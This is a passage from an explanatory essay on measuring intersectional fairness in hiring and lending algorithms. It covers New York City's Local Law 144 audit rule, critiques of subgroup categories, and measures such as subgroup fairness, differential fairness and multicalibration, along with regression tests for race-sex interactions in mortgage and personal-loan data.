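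New York City's Local Law 144 does require employers to look at combinations when they use software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and all 14 combinations. These are all 23 groups that the counting formula gives for two characteristics of those sizes (3 × 8 − 1). The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate in the same table, and the employer publishes the results. The rule sets no pass mark and covers only race, ethnicity and sex.

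The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the people in the data. The published summary must then give the reason, the category's size and its selection rate. The auditor must also state how many people were of unknown race or sex, but need not say how many of them the tool selected.

The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. Among the 14 combinations, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below 0.8, with a ratio of 0.789. These 17 women make up 0.7% of applicants, so the auditor could leave out the one ratio that would raise a concern. That might be reasonable in this case, because the tool selected seven of them, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

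The percentage is still a strange way to decide which groups are too small. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a group of four people is 2.4% of the total, so the auditor has to include it. At a bank with a million applicants, the same rule would let an auditor drop a group of 19,999. A minimum number of people would make more sense, because the reliability of a rate depends mainly on the group's size, not its share of the total. Wang and colleagues, for example, included a detailed racial group only if it had at least 300 people, with at least 30 for each of the two outcomes.

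A percentage floor also works badly with long lists. No more than 50 separate cells can each contain at least 2% of the applicants, so a lender with the 144 cells in the earlier example could ignore at least 94 of them.

The city's example also contains a mistake. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50%. In the table of combinations, it selects 43.9% of Hispanic men and 43.2% of Hispanic women, which can't average to 50%. If the table of combinations is right, the ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.84, not the published 0.97. A lender can catch errors like this by adding up its cells and comparing the totals with those for its single-characteristic groups.

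The New York rule, which took effect in July 2023, uses categories from the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which employers tell the EEOC the race and sex of their workers. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the report. If the agency does so, the city will probably need to write the categories into its own rule.

### Do cells miss the point?

Some critics think no list of groups, however complete, captures what intersectionality means. Kong argues that computer scientists have turned a theory about power into a way of sorting people. In her view, Black women are oppressed because racism and sexism shape their lives together, not merely because they belong to two categories at once. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of research on AI fairness, takes up her complaint that the field often reduces intersectionality to fairness between subgroups.

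Kong's main example is face recognition software that makes the most mistakes on Black women, partly because the training data contain few pictures of them. She traces this shortage to poorly paid workers who collect images and may think of white people or men as typical humans, and to technology companies with few Black women on staff to notice the gap. Dividing the test results into more groups doesn't change these causes.

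Likewise, if a lending model gives Black women lower scores because local employers wouldn't hire them, their 48% approval rate doesn't show that history. A lender could adjust its model until approval rates matched across groups, but Black women would still have shorter work records and lower savings.

But a lender can use approval rates to decide where to investigate. Kong wants researchers to keep using categories, but to study them in relation to power. Some computer scientists already draw on the theory. Foulds and colleagues begin from "interlocking systems of power and oppression" and propose their measures as a way to detect the effects of those systems. Kong's criticism is convincing against anyone who claims that a lender is fair because its intersectional groups have equal approval rates, but it is a much less convincing reason not to calculate those rates.

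Kong also argues that equal acceptance rates can preserve inequality. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy and it accepts a third of each group, it admits ten white men and one Black woman, and the field remains overwhelmingly white and male. Loan approval rates likewise leave out people who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal. Kong's remedy, a higher acceptance rate for the disadvantaged group, would usually be illegal in lending if it meant treating applicants differently by race or sex.

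A table of approvals also covers only one decision. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, describe "sequential" discrimination, in which a person meets different obstacles at different stages. In their example, an older disabled woman applying for a job might face discrimination because of her sex at one stage, her disability at the next and her age at the last. A borrower could similarly face obstacles from a branch employee, then from the credit model, then in the interest rate. The lender can make a separate table for each stage if it has kept records of the people who dropped out at each one.

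Kong's other major objection is that researchers have no good place to stop dividing groups. If fairness requires equal treatment of every combination of characteristics, they have to keep dividing until each group contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no characteristics would produce more than a billion combinations. If researchers stop earlier, they have to decide which groups don't count, which Kong regards as a repeat of fairness gerrymandering. She particularly objects to leaving out groups because they are too small for reliable statistics, since a group may be small in the data because of the oppression it suffers. Gohar and Cheng share the worry and want more of the people affected to help choose the groups.

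The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a fixed list of characteristics, so a lender checking its compliance doesn't have to consider others, such as which coast an applicant went to college on. Kong objects to relying on legal lists because they leave out people who need protection, and she points out that the law only recently began to recognize discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. She is right that the statute can't settle who deserves protection, but it can still determine what a compliance check has to cover, and a lender is free to add to it. The harder problem is that even the characteristics on the legal list, once divided into categories, produce hundreds of groups.

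In a more practical reply, Wang and colleagues accept that people will have to choose categories, and think the choice should rest on knowledge of the groups' history and on tests of different choices. They also separate the groups used to build a model from those used to check it, so a developer who trains on ten groups can still check a hundred. When a small group's results are uncertain, they suggest showing the uncertainty and giving a larger group's result beside it, instead of leaving the small group out. If important characteristics are missing from the data, they recommend considering whether to collect them, taking privacy into account.

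This doesn't fully escape Kong's dilemma, because someone still has to decide which history is relevant and how finely to divide the groups. But it makes those choices easier to challenge. The New York rule is a useful model for this, despite its odd minimum group size. An auditor who leaves out a group's ratio has to say so, give a reason and publish the group's numbers, so a Native American woman can look up how the software treated women like her and dispute the decision to exclude them.

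## Measuring disparity across many overlapping groups

A lender with a list of groups can use a computer to work out each group's approval rate, but it then needs to reduce hundreds of rates to a figure that it can track from year to year or set a limit on. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and the choice matters. For example, one well-known measure gives Black women at the invented lender, 48% of whom are approved, exactly the same score as white women, 70% of whom are approved.

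### Gaps and ratios between cells

The simplest measures compare the cells with the highest and lowest approval rates. If P(approved | a) is the probability that the lender approves someone in cell a, then:

Largest gap = max P(approved | a) − min P(approved | a)

Lowest ratio = min P(approved | a) ÷ max P(approved | a)

For the invented lender, the gap between Black men and Black women is 24 points and the ratio is 0.67. The ratio applies the four-fifths ratio to cells, so these measures are the closest to the statistics that courts and regulators use for disparate impact.

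The difference between two approval rates and their ratio can give very different impressions. If a lender approves 5% of applicants in one cell and 1% in another, the gap is four percentage points and the ratio is 0.2. With rates of 95% and 91%, the gap is the same but the ratio is 0.96.

Gohar and Cheng describe a general version, max-min fairness, which applies the ratio to any measure of how well a model serves each group, such as accuracy. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair system should make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Its weakness is that a group of three people can determine the result.

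### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues deal with tiny groups by giving them less weight. For each group g, they take the difference between its approval rate and the overall approval rate, and multiply it by the group's share of the population. A lender satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ (gamma) if, for every group on its list:

P(g) × |P(approved) − P(approved | g)| ≤ γ

The invented lender approves 65.6% of applicants overall, which gives these scores:

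| Group | Share of applicants | Approval rate | Difference from overall rate | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.1 | 48% | −17.6 points | 0.0176 |
| White women | 0.4 | 70% | +4.4 points | 0.0176 |
| Black men | 0.1 | 72% | +6.4 points | 0.0064 |
| White men | 0.4 | 64% | −1.6 points | 0.0064 |
| Black applicants | 0.2 | 60% | −5.6 points | 0.0112 |
| White applicants | 0.8 | 67% | +1.4 points | 0.0112 |
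| Women | 0.5 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Men | 0.5 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 |

The lender's result is the worst score of any group, 0.0176. Black women and white women both have this score, although one group has a large disadvantage and the other a slight advantage.

The tie is easier to understand in numbers of loans. At the overall approval rate, the lender would have approved 656 Black women instead of 480, and 2,624 white women instead of 2,800, a difference of 176 in each case. Subgroup fairness treats 176 missing approvals among 1,000 people as equal to 176 extra approvals among 4,000. It also ignores the direction of the difference, so a lender has to compare the rates to see which group was approved less often.

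No US anti-discrimination rule multiplies a gap by the size of the group. The closest practice lets employers skip groups that make up less than 2% of applicants, but it drops those groups completely and leaves the others at full weight.

### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues started from the four-fifths rule and extended it to combinations of characteristics. A lender satisfies differential fairness at level ε (epsilon) if, for every pair of cells a and b, and for both approval and denial:

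e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | a) ÷ P(outcome | b) ≤ e^ε

A lender that treats every cell alike has an ε of 0. To find ε for the invented lender, take the natural logarithm of the largest ratio for each outcome:

- Approvals: ln(0.72 ÷ 0.48) = 0.405
- Denials: ln(0.52 ÷ 0.28) = 0.619

The larger figure counts, so ε is 0.619. Black women are e^0.619, or 1.86, times as likely as Black men to be turned down.

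A four-fifths ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.223, but differential fairness is stricter because it also covers denials. Under the ordinary four-fifths test, a lender that approves 72% of Black men has to approve at least 57.6% of every other cell. An ε of 0.223 also limits every cell's denial rate to 35%, which is 1.25 times the 28% rate for Black men. Every cell would therefore need at least 65% approval, and white men, at 64%, would fall short too.

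Including denials can produce odd results when denials are rare. A lender that approves 99% of one cell and 98% of another has an ε of 0.693, worse than the invented lender's, because it denies the second cell twice as often. Yet most people would probably find the invented lender's record more troubling.

Foulds and colleagues also interpret ε as a limit on how much an outcome reveals about a person. The invented lender has equal numbers of Black women and Black men among its applicants, so someone who learns that a Black applicant was refused can infer that the odds of the applicant being a woman are 520 to 280, or 1.86 to 1.

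"An Intersectional Definition of Fairness" limits ε, a measure of the disparity in outcomes between groups. It offers two variants of this condition for people who think some gaps are legitimate. One subtracts the training data's ε from the model's, to measure only the disparity the model adds. The other applies the condition separately within each category of a legitimate factor, such as the type of loan.

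The second variant comes with a theorem that a lender who meets the condition within each category also meets it overall. That claim is true if every cell applies for the same mix of loans, but not in general. Suppose a lender approves 80% of car loans and 40% of credit cards, regardless of race or sex. If three-quarters of Black women want cards and three-quarters of Black men want car loans, the lender approves 50% of Black women and 70% of Black men overall, so ε is 0 for each product but not for the two together.

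### Should small groups count for less?

Foulds and colleagues object that subgroup fairness gives the least protection to the minorities who need it most. In their example, a model gives the favorable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the minority's subgroup fairness score is 0.175. If the minority is 1% of the population, the score falls to 0.007, though the model treats each member just as badly. The ε for differential fairness is 2.08 in both cases. When they computed subgroup fairness scores for the groups in a well-known census dataset, larger groups tended to have higher scores, so a small group was unlikely to determine the overall result.

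The main argument for weighting each group's gap by the group's size is statistical. A lender wants to know how its model treats groups in general but has only a sample of past applications. Kearns and colleagues prove that with enough data, the weighted gaps in the sample will be close to the true ones for all the groups at once. The amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the models and the family of groups, not on the size of the smallest group. The equivalent guarantee for differential fairness requires a reasonable number of people in every cell.

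One person can dominate the measure if cells aren't weighted by their share of applicants. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) makes this point about algorithms that sort people into clusters, and it applies equally to loans. If a cell contains one applicant and the lender refuses her, the cell's approval rate is 65.6 points below the overall rate. Weighting that gap by her share of the 10,000 applicants reduces it to about 0.007 points.

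Foulds and colleagues reply that the two measures have different purposes. Kearns and colleagues want to stop someone from hiding discrimination in any of a vast number of subgroups, while Foulds and colleagues want to protect combinations of two or three characteristics. These combinations often form 4 to 32 cells, and Foulds and colleagues think a developer can usually find enough data for each. They still accept subgroup fairness as valid, and note that a utilitarian might favor it because helping a larger group helps more people.

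The statistical argument is a good reason to be careful with small groups, but the weight has the same flaw as New York's 2% rule because it depends on a group's share of the population. If the invented lender had 10 million applicants, it would know the approval rate for its million Black women to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but their weight would still be 0.1.

Even with 10,000 applicants, weighting each gap by the group's share discounts small groups more than chance variation justifies. Chance variation in a group's approval rate shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so multiplying each gap by the square root of the group's share would leave roughly the same chance variation in the scores of large and small groups. Black women would then score 0.056 and white women 0.028. A lender comparing a few groups with many applicants each has little reason to use the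 full weight. A lender searching through thousands of groups has more reason to use it, as long as it doesn't take a low score as proof that a small group is doing well.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, propose comparing the makeup of two sets of people. For a lender, these could be the applicants it approved and those it denied:

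Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy = max over all groups g of |P(g | approved) − P(g | denied)|

Black women are 7.3% of the people the invented lender approved and 15.1% of those it denied, a difference of 7.8 points. White women are 42.7% of the approved and 34.9% of the denied, also a difference of 7.8 points.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that each group's discrepancy equals its subgroup fairness score divided by the product of the overall approval and denial rates. Here that is 0.0176 ÷ (0.656 × 0.344), or 0.078. The divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is always worst on both measures, and the objection about small minorities applies to both.

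The new measure's main advantage is that it needs relatively little data. The amount needed grows in proportion to the number of characteristics, whereas it can grow exponentially for standard ways of comparing two populations. The new measure can still require a lot of data. By the formula in the 2025 paper, the invented lender could be 95% confident only that the true discrepancy is at most 14 points above the measured 7.8. The software package *humancompatible.detect* (2025) finds the group with the largest discrepancy and can also check whether a particular group's discrepancy exceeds a chosen limit.

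Other researchers use a group's size to judge how certain a gap is. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that weighting by size still requires an arbitrary limit, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares each group with everyone else and tests whether the gap is bigger than chance would explain. At the invented lender, the approval rate for Black women is 19.6 points below everyone else's (95% confidence interval about 16 to 23 points), and the rate for white women is 7.3 points above everyone else's (about 5 to 9 points). Chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap, and this comparison clearly shows that the gap for Black women is bigger. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also averages its results over all groups, and a lender that looked only at the average could miss one badly treated group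 among hundreds.

Some new measures go beyond yes-or-no decisions. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) covers models that predict a number, which for a lender might be an interest rate or a credit limit. *MESD* (2026) compares how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are across cells. This could matter to lenders because they must give rejected applicants reasons. If a trivial change in an applicant's file often altered the stated reasons for Black women but rarely for white men, comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem.

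### When fairness for cells protects larger groups

For most measures, fairness between cells provably guarantees fairness between the larger groups they form, such as all women. A lender with 144 cells that uses one of these measures therefore does not need to test the larger groups separately.

Suppose a group g is made up of several cells, and q(a) is the share of the group's members who belong to cell a. These shares add up to 1, and the group's approval rate is the weighted average of its cells' rates:

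P(approved | g) = sum over the cells in g of q(a) × P(approved | a)

The approval rate for any larger group is a weighted average of the rates for its cells, so it lies between the lowest and highest cell rates. No two larger groups can therefore be further apart than the two most extreme cells. The same is true of denial rates, so ε can't increase when cells are combined. For the invented lender, ε is 0.619 across the four cells, 0.192 between the two races and 0 between the sexes.

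Foulds and colleagues prove this for differential fairness. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, extend it to any measure that is "quasi-convex", meaning that a mixture of cells never scores worse than the worst cell in it. (Their appendix says "quasiconcave" in places, but the proof uses quasi-convexity.)

The result depends on some conditions:

- The larger group must consist of whole cells. If the cells cover only race and sex, equal rates across them guarantee nothing for older women.
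- The group's rate must be an average of its cells' rates. This works for approval rates and error rates, but not for every measure of accuracy. One common measure is the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter. In a larger group, the two may come from different cells, and the model may be bad at comparing people across cells.
- The lender must apply the same limit to every group, without weighting by size.

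Subgroup fairness does not meet the last condition. Suppose a lender with the same mix of applicants approves 75.6% of men and 55.6% of women, regardless of race. Women are half the applicants and their approval rate is ten points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. White women score 0.04 and Black women 0.01, because each group is a smaller share of applicants. If γ is set at 0.04, every combination of race and gender passes, but women as a whole fail. In real data on criminal defendants, Foulds and colleagues found a subgroup fairness score of 0.066 for gender alone and 0.060 for race and gender combined. A lender that uses subgroup fairness therefore has to check the larger groups separately.

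The proof does not work in reverse, since the invented lender has equal rates for men and women but very unequal rates across cells.

Yang and colleagues show that a model can end up with this pattern just by maximizing accuracy. In their example, three independent yes-or-no characteristics divide people into eight equal cells. In credit terms, 86.4% of people with all three characteristics would repay, compared with 25.6% of people with none. Suppose a lender must approve people with and without each characteristic at equal rates. One of the most accurate ways to do this approves only 46.4% of people with all three characteristics and 65.6% of those with none, and makes the wrong decision for 10% of applicants. If the lender must approve all eight cells at the same rate, the lowest possible error rate is 14.8%.

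### Calibration and multicalibration

The measures so far compare who gets a loan. Another approach is to check whether the model's predictions are accurate for each group. A model is calibrated for a group if about 80% of the members given an 80% chance of repaying do repay, and the same holds for every other score.

Calibration for large groups can hide errors in smaller ones. Suppose the invented lender's model gives 1,000 applicants a score of 80%, and they repay as follows:

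| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 330 of 400 (82.5%) | 310 of 400 (77.5%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| **Black** | 70 of 100 (70%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| **Both races** | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

On average, the score is exactly right for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but it is ten percentage points too low for Black women. If the lender approved only applicants with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%, it would reject Black women even though 90% of them would repay.

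To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration. A model satisfies it at level α (alpha) if, for every group g in a large collection and every score v:

|P(repays | g, score = v) − v| ≤ α

The collection includes only groups above a minimum size, and the full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

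The groups don't have to be defined by protected characteristics. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated for the community as a whole but underrates the residents who would repay. Multicalibration rules this out if the collection includes a group that picks out those residents, such as people with a record of paying rent on time.

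The dispute over group size comes up here too. The version of the formula in Gohar and Cheng's survey averages the error over everyone with a given score, so it multiplies each group's error by the group's share of those people. The ten-point error for Black women then counts as one point. With α set at 0.05, the lender fails the original test but passes this one.

No anti-discrimination rule requires multicalibration. It is most relevant to the law when a lender defends against a disparate-impact claim by arguing that its model serves a legitimate business need by predicting repayment. That defense is much weaker if the model underestimates repayment by the group that is suing.

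### Which rates to equalize when repayment differs

When groups repay at different rates, a lender usually can't achieve equal approval rates, equal error rates and calibration together. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 600 of 1,000 in group B. The model gives each applicant either a 90% or a 40% chance of repaying, and the lender approves those with 90%.

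| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 90% | 800 people, of whom 720 would repay | 400 people, of whom 360 would repay |
| Score of 40% | 200 people, of whom 80 would repay | 600 people, of whom 240 would repay |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 90% | 60% |
| Approval rate among people who would default | 40% | 10% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, and the lender uses the same cutoff for everyone. But the lender turns away 40% of the good borrowers in group B and only 10% of those in group A. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite several proofs that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible except in special cases, such as when the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly. *MIFair* (2026) shows a similar conflict in census data, where a model trained to satisfy one fairness criterion across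 all pairs of subgroups did not satisfy another.

Foulds and colleagues argue for statistical parity, which here means equal approval rates, because differences in measured risk often result from earlier unfairness. They add that predicting an outcome and deciding who gets a loan are different tasks, so the most accurate prediction needn't determine the decision. But equalizing approval rates would lead to more defaults. To raise group B's approval rate to 80%, the lender would have to approve 400 people with a score of 40%, and 240 of them would default, which would hurt those borrowers as well as the lender.

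The argument for equal error rates is that people who would repay a loan deserve the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. This is close to the aim of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though the Act doesn't require a statistical test for it. Kearns and colleagues define a version of subgroup fairness for error rates, which applies the same formula only to people who would default and measures how often the lender mistakenly approves them. A lender worried about unfair refusals would count people who would repay instead.

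Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object that unequal error rates can arise from unavoidable uncertainty. They imagine a forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, and it rains on exactly those shares of days. The first city's mayor complains that the forecast put the chance of rain too high on the days that stayed sunny, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. Likewise, the model can't distinguish the 240 good borrowers in group B with a score of 40% from the 360 people who would default.

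Calibration is a better defense of a lender's forecast than of the lender's conduct, because the lender can often learn more about its applicants, for example by looking at rent payments. A better model could then separate many of the good borrowers from the others, but calibration alone gives the lender no reason to seek that information or improve its model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't correct for unfair data, and that preferential treatment may sometimes be justified because past discrimination has lowered a group's earnings.

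A lender can provably make any model multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, so the lender doesn't have to choose between this kind of fairness and profit. But Foulds and colleagues consider multicalibration a weaker standard because it concerns how reliable the predictions are, not who gets loans.

Lenders also never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. They can calculate approval rates for every group, but they can check calibration directly only among borrowers, and they have to estimate how many good applicants they turned away. A sensible approach is to use gaps in approval rates to find groups that need attention, then check whether approved borrowers from those groups repay more often than the model predicted. If Black women given an 80% chance of repaying actually repay 90% of the time, the model underestimates them, and the lender would benefit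 from correcting it. If they repay 80% of the time, the scores are accurate at that level, and the lender still has to decide whether the gap in approvals is acceptable.

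## Testing whether a combination fares worse than its parts predict

Black women can have a lender's lowest approval rate simply because the lender disadvantages both women and Black applicants. They can also face a disadvantage that the separate effects of race and sex don't explain. Statisticians call this extra disadvantage an interaction.

### Adding up the disadvantages

The interaction is the gap between women and men in one race minus the same gap in the other. The table compares the invented lender with a second one, the "additive lender", which has the same mix of applicants.

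| | Invented lender | Additive lender |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 64% | 75% |
| White women | 70% | 66% |
| Black men | 72% | 63% |
| Black women | 48% | 54% |
| Women minus men, white applicants | +6 points | −9 points |
| Women minus men, Black applicants | −24 points | −9 points |
| Interaction | −30 points | 0 |

Black women have the lowest approval rate at both lenders. At the additive lender, being a woman lowers the approval rate by 9 points regardless of race, and being Black lowers it by 12 points regardless of sex, so Black women's rate is 21 points below white men's. At the invented lender, white women's rate is 6 points higher than white men's and Black men's is 8 points higher. Adding the two effects would predict a 78% approval rate for Black women, but their actual rate is 30 points lower.

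The two lenders need different remedies. If the additive lender closed its sex gap and its race gap, Black women would have a 75% approval rate, like everyone else. The invented lender has no overall sex gap to close. If it closed its race gap by raising the approval rates of Black women and Black men by 7 points each, Black women would still be at 55% and Black men at 79%.

A lender can fail the four-fifths test for Black women even without an interaction between race and sex, though, because the separate gaps add up. The additive lender passes the test on sex (0.88) and on race (0.83), but it approves Black women at only 0.72 times the rate for white men.

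Disadvantages can also partly offset each other. Dietrich, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, calls this a dampening effect in *Does Multiple Jeopardy Exist in Mortgage Markets?* (2009). Dietrich suggests that when an applicant belongs to several groups, a lender may associate the applicant less strongly with any one of them.

### The regression test

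With more than a few applicants and some information about their finances, an analyst would normally use a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each of several factors while holding the others fixed:

Approved = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × Woman + b₃ × (Black × Woman) + controls + error

"Approved", "Black" and "Woman" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the product of "Black" and "Woman" is 1 only for Black women. Without controls, the invented lender's figures give b₀ = 64 points (the approval rate for white men), b₁ = +8, b₂ = +6 and b₃ = −30. The interaction b₃ has a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −35 to −25, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The interval would be much wider if the groups were small.

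Without the interaction term, the regression gives an effect of zero for women and −7 points for Black applicants, and predicts that the lender approves 60% of Black women. Including race and sex in the same regression is therefore not enough to test the combination.

The analyst should also test the total, b₁ + b₂ + b₃, which compares Black women with white men and is −16 points here. Dietrich points out that the total can be statistically significant even if none of its components is.

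### Percentage points or odds

An interaction can appear or disappear depending on the scale. Fishbein and Woodall (2006), in *Women are Prime Targets for Subprime Lending*, provide a real example from their work for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. They counted a mortgage as subprime if its interest rate was at least three percentage points above that of a comparable Treasury security. Among home buyers earning more than twice their area's median income in 2005, these shares had subprime loans:

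| | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 46.0% | 39.9% | 6.1 points | 1.28 |
| White borrowers | 13.3% | 9.7% | 3.6 points | 1.43 |

Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. The sex gap is larger among Black borrowers when measured in percentage points, which suggests that Black women face an extra penalty, but smaller when measured as a ratio of odds, which suggests that their combined disadvantage is less than the separate race and sex gaps predict. Both calculations are correct. They can differ because the same proportional change in odds produces a bigger change in percentage points when the starting rate is near 50% than when it is near 10%.

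This matters because analysts often use logistic regression for yes-or-no decisions, and its coefficients measure odds. Dietrich warns that the interaction coefficient in such a model can have the opposite sign from the interaction in percentage points, and that the usual significance test doesn't apply to the percentage-point interaction. He used the simpler equation above for his main tests, although it can predict approval rates below 0% or above 100%.

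Percentage points are probably the better choice for a lender that wants to know how many applicants are affected, because they are easier to convert into numbers of people. The lender should still publish the rates for all four cells so that readers can try both scales. The choice hardly matters for the invented lender, because women do better than men among white applicants and worse among Black applicants, and no change of scale can make those gaps equal.

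### What the controls take away

Without controls, a regression may compare people with very different finances. Mortgage analysts therefore usually control for the applicant's credit score, debt payments as a share of income, and the loan as a share of the home's value. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that these three controls cut the racial and ethnic gaps in denial rates by roughly half among applications from 2018 and 2019.

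It doesn't follow that half of the gap was fair. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examined mortgage applications in New York State in 2022, when lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Black applicants' average income was about $144,000, compared with $205,000 for white applicants, and they wanted to borrow a larger share of the home's value. The paper treats these differences as ways that structural inequality affects loan decisions. If past discrimination left a family with less money for a deposit, controlling for the deposit removes the effect of that discrimination from the estimate.

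On the other hand, a small deposit makes a loan riskier whatever the reason for it, and the lender may not have contributed to the family's lack of savings. A regression with controls is better for testing whether a lender treats similar files differently, while one without them measures how unequal the results are.

Too many controls can make the test useless. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, explain that if an automated model doesn't use race or sex, a regression that controls for everything the model does use should find no effect of either. The same is true of their interaction. If the invented lender's low rate for Black women comes from a rule that rewards long service with one employer, controlling for length of service would make most of the −30 points disappear. That would identify the cause of the gap but wouldn't show that the lender needs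 the rule. A sensible analyst would start without controls, add them a few at a time, and report how the interaction changes at each step.

### Race and sex in mortgage lending

In their best-known kind of comparison, between the two extremes, Fishbein and Woodall found that Black women who bought homes in 2005 were 256% more likely than white men to get a subprime loan. The figure comes from nearly two million home-purchase loans by 22 large lenders and their affiliates. It does not control for income, credit score, debts or deposit, although they also give separate results for three income bands.

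The subprime shares were 61.3% for Black women, 58.0% for Black men, 21.6% for white women and 17.2% for white men. Adding the separate effects of race and sex to the white men's rate predicts 62.4% for Black women, slightly more than the actual figure. Black men were 237% more likely than white men to have a subprime loan, so the large disparity was almost entirely racial, with no extra penalty overall for the combination of race and sex. Within the three income bands, from lowest to highest, the interaction (the actual rate for Black women minus the predicted rate) was −0.7, −2.0 and +2.5 percentage points.

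Dietrich tested for interactions directly. He began without controls, using applications from 2005 to the 22 largest national banks, and required at least 50 approvals and 50 denials in every group. Only 11 banks had enough applications to test Black women. At those banks, the interaction between being Black and being female ranged from lowering the denial rate by 3.3 percentage points to raising it by 5.8.

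He then used files from three fair lending examinations, which let him control for credit scores, loan size relative to home value and other factors. The interaction for Black women was −0.6, −1.7 and +0.3 points. Only the −1.7 was statistically significant, and it meant fewer denials than race and sex separately would predict. Asian women had appeared to fare worse than predicted at several banks in the data without controls, but that pattern also faded once the controls were added.

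Dietrich estimated 24 interactions in denial rates across all the pairs of race, ethnicity and sex in the examinations. Six were significant at the 95% level, and all six meant fewer denials than the separate effects predict. He reasonably concludes that interactions are important and that examiners should test for them, but his controlled results on loan approvals support dampening much more than compounding.

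His data have an awkward feature. He counted an application as female if either applicant was a woman, so a Black woman applying alone was in the same group as a Black married couple. More recent work suggests that this matters:

- The Minneapolis Fed's *Higher mortgage denials for solo applicants feed racial disparities in lending* compares solo applicants after adjusting for application characteristics. Lenders denied white, Black and Latino men more often than women of the same race.
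- *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* finds that racial gaps are larger for single applicants than for pairs of co-applicants, especially among Black and Latino applicants.
- Among joint applications in 2018 and 2019, those headed by women had worse outcomes than those headed by men, and the difference was substantially larger for Black and Latino applicants than for white applicants.

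A Black woman may do better than a Black man when each applies alone, but worse when each heads a joint application. An analyst who pools solo and joint applications could find no interaction because the two patterns offset each other.

### Combinations in small personal loans

The clearest evidence that a combination can matter more than its parts comes from Spain and involves age and family, not race. In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) studied 129,457 borrowers who took loans of up to €700 between 2013 and 2019. They trained a model to predict repayment without data on sex, age, marital status or children, then checked its decisions for groups defined by those characteristics.

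Their measure averages two gaps between groups, one in approvals among people who repaid and the other in approvals among people who defaulted. A negative score means that the model favors the comparison group. Kim and colleagues treated anything between −0.10 and +0.10 as fair. These are the scores for borrowers under 25 compared with older borrowers:

| Borrowers included | Score for under-25s |
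|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.006 |
| Single | +0.023 |
| Married | −0.151 |
| No children | +0.023 |
| One or two children | −0.121 |

Age appears to make no difference overall because most young borrowers are single and childless. But among married borrowers, those under 25 do much worse. The score for married borrowers is 0.174 lower than for single ones, and that difference is the interaction between age and marriage.

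This pattern was already in the repayment data, where 52% of young married borrowers repaid, compared with 64% of all young borrowers and 66% of all married ones. Even a well-calibrated model can produce such scores when repayment rates differ this much. The scores therefore show that young married people who would repay have a harder time getting a loan, but not that the model's estimates of their risk are wrong.

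Sex made little difference in any pair. The largest gap was −0.042, for women with three or more children compared with similar men. The data don't include race, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether the interactions were statistically significant. They also had repayment records only for people who had received loans.

Coots and colleagues found no such unexpected result in the United States. They compared the profit on each group's loans, using 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, so higher profits from one group suggest that the lender is charging it too much. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than those to white, Hispanic or Asian borrowers.

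The results for combinations were similar. Within each racial group, loans to men earned less than loans to women, so separate checks by race and by sex would have revealed the main patterns. The study covers prices but not refusals, and it infers race and sex from names and addresses, which may make differences between combinations harder to detect.

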